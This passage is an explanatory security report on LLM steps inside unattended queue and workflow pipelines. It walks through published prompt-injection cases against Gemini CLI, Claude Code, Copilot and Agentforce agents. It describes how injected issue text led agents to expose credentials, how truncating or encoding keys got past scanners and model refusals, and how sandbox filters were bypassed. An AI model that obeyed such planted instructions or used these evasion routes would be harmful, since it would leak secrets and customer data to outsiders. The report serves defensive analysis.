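# Security of queue-driven and workflow-based AI pipelines that take in untrusted content without an HTTP request

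## How text reaches a model without a web request

Companies increasingly run large language models as single steps inside automated jobs. Such a job might sort incoming email, label bug reports or summarise a customer's account, and it usually runs unattended. A trigger is the event that starts the job, such as a message in a queue, a new email, a new database record or a timer. A pipeline is the chain of steps that follows, and a model step is one that calls a language model.

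Web security developed around HTTP requests. A browser sends a request and waits for an answer, and firewalls and login checks screen the request on its way in. When a queue message starts a job, the program that calls the model receives no such request, but the text may still come from anyone with an email address. Untrusted content is text or data that someone without authority over the pipeline could have written or altered. The danger is that the model follows instructions in it and later steps act on the result.

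Arcjet, which sells security tools to software developers, gives a typical example. A support agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task) reads an incoming ticket, looks up the customer in the CRM (the company's database of customer records), summarises the account history with a model and drafts a reply. A queue message starts the process, and no step requires a human click. Suppose the agent also sends the reply without waiting for a person to approve it. This extended version, the support-ticket pipeline, is considerably more dangerous and worth following in detail.

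### Brokers, workers and second deliveries

A message broker is software that accepts messages from programs called producers and holds them in queues or topics until other programs, called consumers or workers, read them. Producers and consumers don't have to run at the same time, so a ticket form can accept a thousand complaints in a minute while the workers process them at their own pace. Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), RabbitMQ and Apache Kafka are three widely used brokers.

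SQS, RabbitMQ and Kafka have different ways of tracking which messages have been processed. An SQS worker fetches up to ten messages at a time, and the service hides each one from other workers for a period called the visibility timeout, which is 30 seconds by default, according to AWS's *ReceiveMessage*. A worker that finishes in time deletes the message. If the worker crashes or runs late, the message becomes visible again and another worker can pick it up. RabbitMQ pushes messages to its consumers and, in its safer mode, waits for an acknowledgement. According to RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, a positive acknowledgement lets the broker discard the message, while a negative one includes a flag that sets whether the message returns to the queue. If the connection drops before either arrives, the broker requeues the message automatically. Kafka keeps messages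 in a log, where each has a sequential number called its offset, and every consumer saves its own position in that log.

In all three, the same message can reach a worker twice. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* explains how this happens. If a consumer processes a batch of messages but crashes before saving its new position, its replacement starts from the old position and processes some of the batch again. This is called at-least-once delivery, and it is Kafka's default. A consumer can instead save its position before processing, but then a crash loses messages, which most businesses consider worse than processing them twice. Kafka also offers exactly-once delivery, mainly for data that moves from one Kafka topic to another, but Confluent says that coordinating with an external system is harder. Calling a language-model service and sending an email both involve external systems,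 so the builder of the ticket pipeline cannot prevent duplicates simply by turning on exactly-once delivery.

SQS can also repeat a message because it stores copies on several servers. If one of them is unavailable when the worker deletes the message, the copy on that server survives and may be delivered again later. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* recommends making applications idempotent, meaning that processing a message twice does no more harm than processing it once.

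That demand is manageable for a database update but less so for a model step, because a model can produce different output from the same input. A redelivered ticket may get a different summary the second time, and an instruction buried in the ticket that had no effect the first time could take effect the second time. Default settings make redelivery more likely. If a model step takes 40 seconds under a default 30-second visibility timeout, a second worker can start on the ticket during the last ten seconds, while the first is still processing it.

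A dead-letter queue is a separate queue for messages that no worker could process or that a worker rejected. In SQS, the owner sets *maxReceiveCount*, the number of times workers may receive a message before the service moves it there. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* explains that isolating these messages lets engineers find out why processing failed. Once they have fixed the fault, they can "redrive" the messages, or send them back for another attempt.

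If a worker rejects a hostile ticket by raising an error, SQS treats it like any other failed message and redelivers it until it reaches the receive limit. SQS then moves the ticket to the dead-letter queue, which may also hold legitimate tickets that failed because a database was down. According to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*, the service cannot filter or modify messages during a redrive. An engineer who redrives the queue after the outage therefore sends the hostile ticket back with the others, unless someone has removed it by hand first. The worker can avoid this by recording the refusal elsewhere and deleting the message.

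### Workflow engines, triggers and recorded results

Unlike a broker, which moves messages, a workflow engine keeps track of a whole job. It runs the job as a series of steps, records the progress and retries what fails. In Temporal, one such engine, a step with outside effects is called an activity, and Temporal's *Events and Event History* describes how an activity runs. When the workflow code reaches a line that starts an activity, the worker sends the activity's type and arguments to the Temporal service. The service records this in an append-only log, the event history, and puts a task into a queue. A worker that polls the queue takes the task, runs the function and reports back, and the service records the completion. The engine therefore has its own queue and consumers, and it can also redeliver work. If the activity fails with a retryable error or times out, the service schedules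 it again.

The last rule matters for the step that sends email. If a worker sends the reply but crashes before reporting completion, the service schedules a retry because it can't distinguish this from a failure to send. The customer then gets two replies unless the mail step can detect that the first was already sent.

The event history also lets a job recover from a crash. Temporal describes the recovery as a replay, in which the worker runs the workflow code again against the recorded history until it has rebuilt the state from just before the failure, and then continues. Mistral, a French AI company, offers an engine built on the same idea. Mistral's *Events* states that during replay the engine reads the results of completed activities from the history instead of running them again.

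When a broker delivers the ticket message a second time, the model writes a new summary, whereas a replay reuses the old summary word for word, including anything an outsider managed to get into it. Temporal also lets an operator reset a workflow, which ends the current run and starts a new one with a copy of the history up to a chosen point. If that point is after the summary, the copy includes the bad summary.

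The event history serves as a checkpoint, a saved record of progress that a job can resume from. Checkpoints are a form of shared state, which is anything that one step writes and a later step or run reads. Other examples are variables, database rows, caches, files and comments on a ticket.

GitHub Actions is a workflow engine that lets the maintainers of a software project attach workflows to its repository on GitHub. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists triggers for activity in the repository, scheduled times and events outside GitHub. There are triggers for when someone opens or edits an issue (a bug report or a request), comments, or changes a wiki page. For most of these, GitHub runs the workflow only if its file exists on the repository's default branch, the main line of the project's code. The maintainers therefore decide what the job does, but on a public project a stranger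 can decide when it runs and what text it reads. Editing an issue fires the trigger again by default, so the author of a hostile issue can revise the wording and retry.

GitHub mostly prevents events that a workflow causes with its own standard access token from starting further workflows. The exceptions are two events meant for deliberate hand-offs and some pull requests (proposed code changes), whose runs must be approved by a person with write access. This restriction doesn't stop text from passing between workflows. If one workflow comments on an issue and a person's later comment starts another workflow, the second workflow may well read the whole thread, including the first workflow's comment.

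### What the web front end knew

Arcjet says that conventional web applications had a single entry point, where shared code checked each request's login, the rate of requests and signs of automation before the request reached the application. A web application firewall (WAF) could sit in front of that entry point and inspect every request. According to AWS, its own WAF can match requests by the address they come from, the value of a chosen part of the request, or the rate at which they arrive. It can then count, allow or block the matching requests, or send back a puzzle to test for a human.

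The resources to which AWS customers can attach its web application firewall (WAF) include content delivery networks, load balancers, several kinds of API and a service that manages user logins, but not SQS queues. This supports Arcjet's claim that firewalls do not see what a queue consumer reads. Arcjet's *AI runtime protection* says that the company's own request-based tools do not apply inside queue consumers either, because there is no request object to examine. Arcjet has an interest in the argument, since it sells the alternative, checks inside the application's own code known as guards. It also overstates the claim by extending it to every call that an agent makes to a tool. AWS's firewall can be attached to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a service through which agents reach tools over the network. A firewall can inspect tool calls that pass through such a gateway, but not calls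 to a function inside the worker.

"Without an HTTP request" means that no inbound request exists at the model step, where the program has only a message or a record in front of it. HTTP requests still occur elsewhere in the pipeline. An SQS worker fetches its messages over HTTPS, and AWS rejects the call if the worker has not signed it, but that request is outbound, and the signature proves which worker is reading the queue. There may also be requests further upstream. A customer who files a ticket through a web form has passed the login page and the firewall, and many mail services announce new mail by webhook, an HTTP call from one service to another when something happens. Ordinary defences work on both of these requests.

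What an SQS worker receives shows how much information is lost along the way. The response contains the message body, a checksum of the body, an identifier, a handle for deleting the message, and any attributes the producer attached. On request, AWS adds a few system attributes: when the producer sent the message, how often workers have received it, and a *SenderId*. The *SenderId* identifies the AWS user or role that put the message into the queue, not the person who wrote the text. In the ticket pipeline, that is the company's own intake program, so the value is the same for a customer of ten years and for someone who made up an address this morning. The checksum doesn't identify the writer either, since it confirms only that the body is intact.

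Unless the producer copies them into the message attributes, the message loses the network address, the login session, the result of any test for automation, and the number of other tickets the same person has sent in the last hour. Some designs also carry a trust label, which records how far the source deserves trust, through every later step. But the programmer has to think of including this information when writing the producer, which may be years before anyone adds a model to the other end of the queue.

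Workflow engines have the same gap. Temporal's principal attribution feature, which an owner must enable, stamps each event in the history with the user or service that caused it. The Temporal service sets this value from the authenticated caller, so client code cannot forge it. But the stamp identifies whoever called Temporal, which is again the intake program for a ticket that came in by email.

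A web server checks and answers a request within about a second, but a message can wait in a queue for days, and a record can sit in a database for years, before a model reads it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, treats this delay as one of the differences between attacks on agents and attacks on a plain chatbot, because an attacker can plant harmful text weeks before it takes effect. By then, the logs that might have linked the text to a sender may no longer exist.

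### The ways in

Outside text enters these pipelines at many points, most of them built by people who were not thinking about language models.

| Entry point | How an outsider's words get from there to a model step |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | A mail server accepts a message from almost any sender, and a rule starts a job for each new one. The sender writes the subject, the body, the attachments and the display name. |
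| Support ticket | A form or mail gateway saves the ticket in a database and queues its number. The worker fetches the text that the customer typed. |
| Repository issue | Opening, editing or commenting on an issue fires an event, and the workflow passes the title and body to the model. |
| CRM record | A sign-up form or an import fills in fields such as name, company and notes. A later job reads the whole record. |
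| Uploaded file | The storage service announces a new file, and a worker extracts its text, including text too small or too pale for a person to notice. |
| Log line or sensor reading | A program logs a value that a client supplied, such as a mistyped user name, or a device reports its own label. A monitoring job hands the lines to a model for diagnosis. |
| Scheduled fetch | A timer starts a job that downloads a web page or a news feed. Whoever controls the page controls the text. |

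The scheduled fetch shows why the source of the trigger is a poor guide to the safety of the content. The company owns the timer and nobody outside can control it, but the pipeline then fetches a web page whose author can get text to the model without ever contacting the pipeline.

In its advice on securing workflows that respond to repository events, GitHub (2023) treated the title and body of an issue as untrusted because a workflow is a program that an outside user may be able to start. GitHub's *Script injections* adds labels, commit messages, page names, branch names and email addresses. Branch names look like technical identifiers, but the naming rules are loose enough that an attacker can fit a command into one.

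GitHub's concern there is the shell, the program that runs typed commands. If a workflow pastes an issue title straight into a script, the shell may run part of the title as a command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping such values out of any place where a program would interpret them as code, because the shell's grammar fixes which characters are command and which are data. They can't protect a language model the same way, because it has no fixed division between instructions and data and may treat any text it receives as an instruction.

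### Instructions inside the data

Indirect prompt injection happens when a model follows instructions placed in content that it reads as data. It differs from direct injection, in which a user types the instructions to the model. Nobody types to the model in a ticket pipeline, so every injection from outside is indirect.

The software company Red Hat traces the weakness to the way models take in text. The developer's instructions and the material to work on reach the model as a single stream, and nothing in the architecture separates the two. A program might build the input for a summary by writing "Summarise this ticket for a support agent" and adding the ticket underneath. The model receives both as one sequence and continues it with whatever its training makes likely. Suppose the ticket ends with a line asking that the summary also list every order on the account. The model has to read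 that line to summarise the ticket, and the line differs from a legitimate instruction only in who wrote it, which the text doesn't show.

Developers mark the boundary by putting quotation marks or tags around the ticket, and model makers train their models to give a developer's instructions more weight than other text. Red Hat recommends labelling outside text by its source, presenting it in quoted form, and forbidding the model to obey instructions found inside it. These measures may well help, but the model reads the prohibition in the same stream of text as the instructions it prohibits, and how well the prohibition holds depends on how the model weighs the two. An attacker can try to shift that weighting with better wording, but can't change a shell's grammar that way. Red Hat seems to accept this, since it also insists in the same article that the tools must check authorisation independently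 and that the model must never be the authority.

That insistence stems from an older problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The textbook example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, with permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The user doesn't have to break into anything, because the system checks whether the compiler may write to the file but not whether the user may.

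The worker in the ticket pipeline is a powerful deputy of this sort. It serves every customer, so its credentials usually open every customer's record, and it sends mail under the company's name. Reading those records and sending mail are privileged actions, meaning they access protected data or have an outside effect. The person who submits a ticket can do neither. If a sentence in the ticket changes what the worker looks up or sends, that person has used the worker's authority. Each action still passes the permission check, because the worker is allowed to read records and send mail. Chu makes the general point that harm in such systems can come from a combination of authorised actions, with no single forbidden one for a monitor to catch.

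The compiler was easier to defend because the file name arrived in a known place and its defenders could write code to check it against the user's permissions. In the ticket pipeline, the request can be in any sentence of any field, in any language, and the model may have rewritten it before the worker acts on it.

### The support-ticket pipeline, step by step

Suppose customers can write by email or through a web form. An intake program saves each ticket in a database and puts a message on a queue. A worker picks up the message and starts a five-step job. Each step adds to the shared state that later steps read, and two of the steps call a model.

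| Stage | What the message or shared state contains afterwards | Where an outsider's words are |
|---|---|---|
| Queue message | The ticket number, the time, and the identity of the intake program | Nowhere |
| 1. Read the ticket | The above, plus the sender's name and address, the subject and the body | In every field just added |
| 2. Look up the customer | The above, plus the CRM record: contact details, orders, staff notes, earlier tickets | In the ticket, and in parts of the record: the name as the customer entered it, earlier tickets, notes that quote the customer |
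| 3. Summarise the account (model step) | The above, plus a summary of one or two paragraphs | In the ticket and the record, and possibly in the summary, quoted or reworded |
| 4. Draft the reply (model step) | The above, plus a draft and the address it will go to | Possibly in the draft; certainly in the address, if the job copies it from the ticket |
| 5. Send the reply | The above, plus a copy of the reply on the ticket and a line in the CRM noting the contact | Possibly in both new entries, and in an email that has left the company |

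The message in the first row contains only the ticket number, the time and the identity of the intake program, so a filter that inspected every message on the queue would find none of the hostile text. The worker fetches that text from the company's own database at step 1. If the producer had also put the subject line in the message, as it might for convenience, the message would have contained the outsider's words from the start.

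Step 2 uses no model, but it is the first step that puts private data together with text from a stranger. The job uses the sender's address to find the right record. The address on a web form ticket may belong to someone who logged in, but the address on an emailed ticket is just text the sender wrote, unless the mail server verified it and the intake program kept the result. The job treats both addresses alike because the tickets look the same.

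After step 3, the outsider's words are much harder to identify because the summary is new prose. If the outsider wrote in the ticket that a manager had already approved a refund, the summary may include that claim in the company's house style, without quotation marks. The draft in step 4 is then based on text that a model wrote from the company's own records, which a developer could understandably treat as internal material. The summary doesn't show which claims came from the CRM and which came from the ticket.

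Only step 5 has an effect outside the company, and the usual failures matter most there. Suppose the worker crashes after sending the reply but before deleting the queue message. If only the broker tracks the job, a second worker starts again from step 1, both model steps produce new text, and the customer may get a second, different reply. If a workflow engine has recorded steps 1 to 4, the job resumes at step 5 and sends the same draft again. An engineer who finds a leaked order history in a sent reply would want to know which of these happened, because the recorded draft matches the sent text if the job resumed at step 5 but may differ if it restarted from step 1.

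Support staff need the copy on the ticket and the line in the CRM to see what the company told the customer, but both remain after the job ends. When the same customer writes again next month, step 2 loads the earlier ticket and the CRM line with the rest of the record. The CRM shows the company's own software as the author of that line.

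## Reports of a single step misused by an outsider

Since August 2025, security researchers have published a series of cases in which an outsider's text changed what one model step did. The most detailed cases concern GitHub Actions, because outsiders can read a public project's workflow files but can't inspect a company's ticket pipeline in the same way. From these files, a researcher can learn what starts a job, what text reaches the model and which credentials the job holds, and then rebuild the workflow in their own repository.

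Working on a copy also keeps researchers from stealing real credentials or breaking a project that other people depend on. But a copy can differ from the original in ways that make the attack easier, so a leak from a copy is weaker evidence than a leak from the live system.

### Secrets within reach of an issue

Maintainers of busy projects use models to sort and label new issues, a task called triage. GitHub runs the triage workflow on a temporary machine called a runner, which holds whatever the job needs, such as the project's code, a GitHub access token, the API key for model calls and sometimes a login for a cloud service. Many of these credentials are stored in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches.

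Daelman described the basic attack in *PromptPwnd*, written in December 2025 for Aikido, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. His main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Anyone who opened an issue there started a workflow that put the title and body into Gemini's prompt. The maintainers had passed this text through environment variables, which protected the shell but not the model. The agent could print text and view, edit and comment on issues. It also had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

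A triage agent has good reasons to edit issues, but this ability can also expose secrets. In Daelman's test, instructions in the issue told the agent to replace the issue's text with the API key and the GitHub token. On a public project, anyone could then have read them, so the attacker needed no server of their own to receive them.

Daelman ran the test on a private copy with test credentials and never obtained a valid Google token. Google changed the real workflow within four days of his report, so it evidently accepted that the flaw was real. Daelman gave no severity score. He called the work the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind, which somewhat overstates the result because he attacked only a private copy.

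Other vendors' agents have safer defaults. The GitHub actions for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (an action is a ready-made component that maintainers add to a workflow) normally run only when the person who triggered the event has write access to the repository. Maintainers can lift that restriction so that the agent also responds to strangers. Codex becomes vulnerable only if they also weaken a second setting. Daelman found that with the restriction lifted on Claude Code, an attacker could "almost always" extract a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow kept the issue text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it itself. He doesn't say how many attempts this finding is based on.

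### Protections that covered one route

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he had help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University and confirmed the attack against three widely used agents. The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel attackers use to control machines they have taken over. In Guan's attack, GitHub issues and pull requests carry both the instructions and the stolen data.

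ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a reprint of Guan's post, begins with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an action that has Claude check pull requests for security flaws. The action pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, put no limits on Claude's tools and passed all its environment variables to Claude. In Guan's test repository, a title containing instructions led Claude to collect credentials, which the action posted on the pull request as if they were a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which few maintainers read.

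Anthropic rated this flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score measures how bad a successful attack would be, but many projects were never exposed. Outsiders usually propose code from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and by default GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that such a proposal starts. The attack works only on projects that have overridden this default.

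Anthropic replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command Guan had used to list the credentials, added warnings to the documentation and paid him $100. Guan objected that another command reaches the same data. He wants maintainers to list the few tools an agent may use and refuse everything else, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some.

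His second target was Google's Gemini CLI action. An issue and a few follow-up comments led the agent to post its own API key publicly, and Google paid $1,337 for the report.

GitHub's Copilot agent was the hardest of the three to attack. It starts work on an issue only when somebody assigns it, so the attack needs an unwitting insider. Guan put his instructions in an HTML comment, which the web page doesn't display but the agent reads. The maintainer who assigns the issue sees an ordinary request for help with a bug.

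GitHub had also added three protections outside the model, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, but commands in that shell could still read them from other processes. A scanner checked outgoing code for anything that looked like a credential, but missed the credentials once they were encoded. A firewall limited the agent's network connections but had to allow GitHub itself, so the agent could put the encoded credentials in a pull request for Guan to download. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that posed no significant risk. It reopened the case after Guan showed from the program's own code that the filter should have prevented the exposure, and paid him $500. GitHub described the exposure as a limitation of the design and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

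Microsoft reported a similar gap in the general-purpose Claude Code action in June 2026. Its researchers began looking after noticing injection attempts in public repositories. The action could run shell commands in an isolated sandbox with the secrets removed. But Claude's file-reading tool ran in the main process, outside the sandbox, and Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file. Claude could therefore use the tool to read the Anthropic API key, even though sandboxed shell commands could not.

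Microsoft demonstrated this in a laboratory workflow that accepted issues from users without write access, a setting that turns on Anthropic's protection. The researchers presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude leave off the first few characters of the key. The shortened key no longer looked like a credential, so Claude was less likely to refuse, and GitHub's scanner, which searches for known patterns, missed it. Depending on the workflow, the key could then leave the runner through a web request, a comment or published logs. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version that blocks the sensitive files. Microsoft gave no severity score.

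In *My Agentic Trust Issues*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how his team at Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, got real credentials out of a live Google repository, google/draco. One of Pillar's automated scanners had flagged a Gemini triage workflow there. The workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue, and it ran Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every tool call without asking a person. Pillar opened an issue whose text led Gemini to copy its parent process's environment variables into the public issue. The variables included the Gemini API key and credentials that the job used to prove its identity to other services. Pillar blanked the issue and told Google, which contained the problem in less than a day.

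The same workflow template also ran on the Gemini CLI repository, which has more than 100,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers knew the job read text from strangers, so they kept the GitHub token out of the agent's environment and explained why in a comment in the workflow file. But an earlier step, which downloads the project's code, saves the same token to disk by default, in a file the agent could read.

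The token couldn't change any code, but it could start other workflows. One of these was a test job that had permission to change code and let the caller choose which version of the project to test. An attacker could start this job on their own altered version, steal the job's stronger token and use it to push code to the main branch. Lisichkin warns that the attacker's code would then have gone out to everyone who used the tool.

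Pillar ran this full chain only in its own organisation, on copies of the two workflows. It also relaxed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so that Gemini would follow the injected text. The leak from google/draco is therefore better evidence that an injection could succeed against a workflow in use. The test on the copies shows what else an attacker could do after a successful injection.

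The finding received the maximum CVSS score of 10. Lisichkin attributes the score to a fault in Gemini CLI, which ignored a workflow's allowlist of permitted commands when running in the mode that approves everything. He writes in his summary that Google patched the flaw two days after the report, but his timeline suggests that it took longer. Pillar first reported the flaw on 16 April, Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the next day, and the corrected versions came out on 24 April. Those versions apply the allowlist even when the agent approves its own tool calls.

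### An allowlist under an obsolete name

The April fix had a condition that was easy to miss. In June 2026, Lisichkin found that the Gemini CLI repository's triage workflow still let the agent run any command (*A WIF Of Fresh Access*, 2026).

The workflow's settings appeared to permit only two tools, one for printing text and one for reading files, so the researcher first looked for an attack using only those. The runner held a file of cloud credentials. In his laboratory copy of the workflow, he tried to have Gemini read the file and print it to the job's log a few characters at a time, so that GitHub's masking of secrets would not recognise it. Gemini printed about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long and then lost its place. Even the complete token would have been useful only while the job was running.

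Then one of his automated tests led Gemini to run a Python program, which the allowlist should have blocked. The workflow stored its allowlist under the *coreTools* setting, but newer versions of Gemini CLI read the list from *tools.core* and ignored the old name. Because Gemini CLI found no list and had permission to approve its own tool calls, it fell back on a rule that allowed everything. A maintainer who opened the settings file would still have seen a short, sensible allowlist.

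An outsider who could run any command could easily read the credentials file and send it elsewhere. The file was part of Workload Identity Federation, a system in which GitHub vouches for a running job and Google Cloud grants it temporary access, so companies don't have to store a permanent key. Anyone who holds the file while the job runs can get the same access.

That access should have been narrow, but Google's setup script had given the workflow's cloud account a role that let it impersonate every other service account (an account for a program rather than a person) in the same cloud project. One of these accounts had the Editor role, which carries broad rights over the project, so a stranger who opened an issue could gain those rights.

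Lisichkin never ran the chain against Google's own project. An account name in the public logs matched the setup script's naming scheme, and a member of Google's vulnerability reward programme confirmed to him that the account had the excessive role. He ran the attack on a copy of the workflow that was identical except for a relaxed system prompt, which he used to isolate the configuration fault from the model's tendency to resist suspicious instructions.

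That is a fair way to test a configuration, but it leaves out one of the obstacles a real attacker would face. Lisichkin argues that a determined attacker could practise on a private copy until they found wording that worked against the original prompt. This seems right for a public workflow, where practising takes little effort. It is less clear how many attempts the attacker would then need on the real repository, and each would be a public issue that a maintainer might notice.

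Google said the cloud project was a sandbox used only for triage, so an attacker would probably have gained little from it. Other organisations may have had more to lose. The script came with Google's official action, and the action's documentation directed users to it, so anyone who followed the instructions gave their own cloud account the same role. Google made its first fixes within six days of the 11 June report. It tightened the tool settings, stopped Gemini from reading the credentials file and limited the role to a single account. Lisichkin did not score this finding separately, though he describes the command execution as the same flaw that scored 10 in April.

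PromptPwnd, Comment and Control and both of Pillar's reports all involve Gemini reading GitHub issues, and they appeared within about nine months. Each time, Google closed the route the researchers had used, but the job kept reading strangers' text on a machine that held secrets. Google went further in its Agent Development Kit repository, where it deleted three AI workflows, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026). Microsoft recommends that a workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside, which would have ruled out most of these designs.

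### Sales leads and incoming email

Business software has the same weakness, although outsiders can see much less of it. In September 2025 the security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes it as a prompt injection through Web-to-Lead forms that let an attacker extract customer relationship management (CRM) data. A Web-to-Lead form is the "contact sales" page on a company's website. Whatever a visitor types becomes a lead, a record of a possible customer, in the same database as the records of existing customers.

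A firewall can inspect the form when the visitor submits it, but it is unlikely to block ordinary English in a comments box.

Email gives the attacker even more freedom because no form limits what they write. Zenity, another security company, reported in August 2025 that an outsider could misuse an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio by email. The agent started when an email arrived, so the attacker chose when it ran and what text it read. The support-ticket pipeline starts the same way when a customer writes by email.

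The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, analyses such cases by asking which permissions the software checked. In an attack on Microsoft 365, the software checked that the victim was allowed to see the data but not where the output was going. In October 2025, a researcher at the security company AppOmni found that anyone who knew a user's email address and a secret that was the same everywhere could reach ServiceNow's agents.

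The secret was built into the software, so in practice an attacker needed only the address to pose as that colleague, even an administrator, and use the agents with the colleague's privileges. The software checked those privileges but did not verify who was making the request.

### Requests with nothing hidden in them

In September 2026 Noma described an attack that needs neither a false identity nor an injected instruction, and called it workflow identity hijacking. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives an example in which a stranger writes to a company's public support address and politely asks for information from the finance director's most recent email. The workflow behind the address can read the director's mail, so it finds the information and sends it to the stranger.

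Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, says that prompt injection manipulates how a model follows instructions, whereas a workflow hijacker makes a valid request and exploits the authority the workflow uses to carry it out. Noma reported such a weakness in a product that IT Brew calls Google Workflows, and says Google has confirmed a fix. Google (2026) has also announced identity attribution and user approval of sensitive steps for Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows.

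Alger (2026) collected security executives' reactions in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss*, and they disagreed about how new the attack was. Morey Haber, chief security advisor at BeyondTrust, said that it "is not simply prompt injection", because the model did what it was told and the workflow used someone else's identity to do it. Bradley Smith, BeyondTrust's deputy chief information security officer, called it the confused deputy problem, which the field has known since 1988.

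Smith can be right that Levi's attack is an old problem even if, as Levi says, it is not an injection. Both kinds of attack exploit a confused deputy, but an injection gets the program to misuse its authority by slipping in an instruction, while a hijacker only has to ask.

The boundary between the two attacks is less firm than Levi suggests, though, because it depends on what the developer told the model to do. If the developer wrote "Summarise this email for the support team", a request in the email for the director's mail is an instruction inside data, and a model that fetches the mail has followed an injected instruction. If the developer wrote "Help the person who sent this email", the same request is a legitimate input, and a model that fetches the mail has done what the developer asked. The mail leaks in both cases, and the sender may not know which prompt the developer wrote.

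Comparing the attacks by which defence would stop each one is more useful. One possible defence is a model that never follows instructions hidden in data. Another is a workflow that can access only what the person who started it is allowed to see.

| How the outsider's words arrive | A model that never obeys hidden instructions | A workflow limited to the access of whoever started it |
|---|---|---|
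| A plain request to a support inbox | Doesn't help, because answering requests is the model's task | Helps, because a stranger has no access to the data |
| Instructions in an issue that the stranger opens, as on the Gemini CLI repository | Helps | Helps, provided the limit also covers secrets stored on the runner |
| Instructions hidden in an issue that a maintainer assigns, as with Copilot | Helps | Doesn't help much, because the maintainer has the access that the attacker wants |

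This supports Noma's practical point. If a company spent its whole security budget on resisting injection, its system would still answer an outsider who simply asked. Limiting access isn't a complete solution either, since an attacker can wait for someone with more authority to start the job.

Some products already limit a workflow's access based on the user who triggered it. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes agents that can access only what both the triggering user and the agent's own service account can access. Elastic runs event-based workflows with the privileges of the user whose action produced the event, so a workflow triggered by a new comment has only the commenter's privileges.

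Both rules assume that the person has an account. Someone who emails a support address may not have one, and applied strictly, the rules would then give the workflow no private data. That would make the support-ticket pipeline safe but nearly useless, because customers write in to ask about their own orders. The company would need to verify which customer sent the message and then open only that customer's record.

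Levi's simplest recommendation is that the workflow's first step check the sender's address and drop any email from outside the organisation. This would suit an internal assistant if the mail server has verified the address, but it can't protect a support inbox, which has to accept outside mail. He also recommends an explicit authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action, which would work for both.

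Monitoring is difficult because the attack looks normal. Smith points out in Alger that the logs show an authorised workflow completing an approved task. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, which sells password and access management, recommends recording who made the request, which identity carried it out, what data it accessed and why the system allowed it. A queue worker often can't record who made the request, because the *SenderId* on an SQS message identifies only the program that queued it.

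### Success rates and the number of exposed systems

None of these researchers published a success rate, which a company needs when deciding how much to spend on defence. A single successful leak proves only that a path existed. Lisichkin mentions that Gemini refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name but complied with a request that never mentioned secrets. This suggests that wording matters a great deal, but it is an anecdote about a handful of attempts. In his later report, he says that injections succeed only some of the time and that a model may not follow a multi-step task exactly. He relaxed the system prompt in both of his full demonstrations, which removed the part of the attack most likely to fail.

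A low success rate would not be very reassuring in an unattended pipeline, because the attacker can easily open another issue or send another email and may need only one success to obtain a working credential. But the number of attempts affects whether anyone notices in time, and the reports contain little information about that number.

The reports also do not establish how many systems are exposed. Daelman says that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies but does not name them, and adds that only some of the workflows have a confirmed path to exploitation. Pillar found its vulnerable template in at least eight other Google repositories, which shows how one example can spread through an organisation but not how common such workflows are elsewhere. Smith claims that most enterprises already run workflows open to identity hijacking but provides no survey to support this. Researchers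 also choose their targets and publish their successes, so even a complete list of published cases would not show what share of pipelines is vulnerable.

Most of these claims come from people who sell security products. Aikido, Pillar, Noma and Zenity sell tools for finding or blocking such attacks, and Microsoft has a large security business. The executives in Alger come from similar companies, and their advice tends to match what they sell. For example, the head of Acalvio, which makes decoys for catching intruders, recommends using them.

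Their commercial interest is a good reason to doubt the broad claims about prevalence. It matters less for the individual flaws, because the companies responsible for the affected products had reason to dispute them and mostly didn't. Google published a security advisory and rewrote its setup script, and Anthropic rated a flaw in its own action as critical. GitHub resisted at first, arguing that it already knew about the problem.

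## Reports of content crossing from one step to the next

An attacker who misleads one model step gains only that step's abilities. A triage agent may only be able to comment and add labels, and a model that summarises a support ticket can only write a summary. The harm grows when a more powerful step acts on that output.

Three kinds of content can cross between steps in this way. An instruction crosses when one step stores or passes on text and a later model follows it. A trusted value crosses when ordinary program code treats something an outsider influenced, such as a command posted from a staff account, as proof of permission. Serialized data, which is objects converted to text or bytes for saving or sending, is dangerous when loading it makes the receiving program create objects or run code that an attacker chose. These kinds need different defences, because a model that never followed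 hidden instructions would stop the first but not a malicious serialized object, which can take over a worker without any model reading it.

### Agents that recruit other agents

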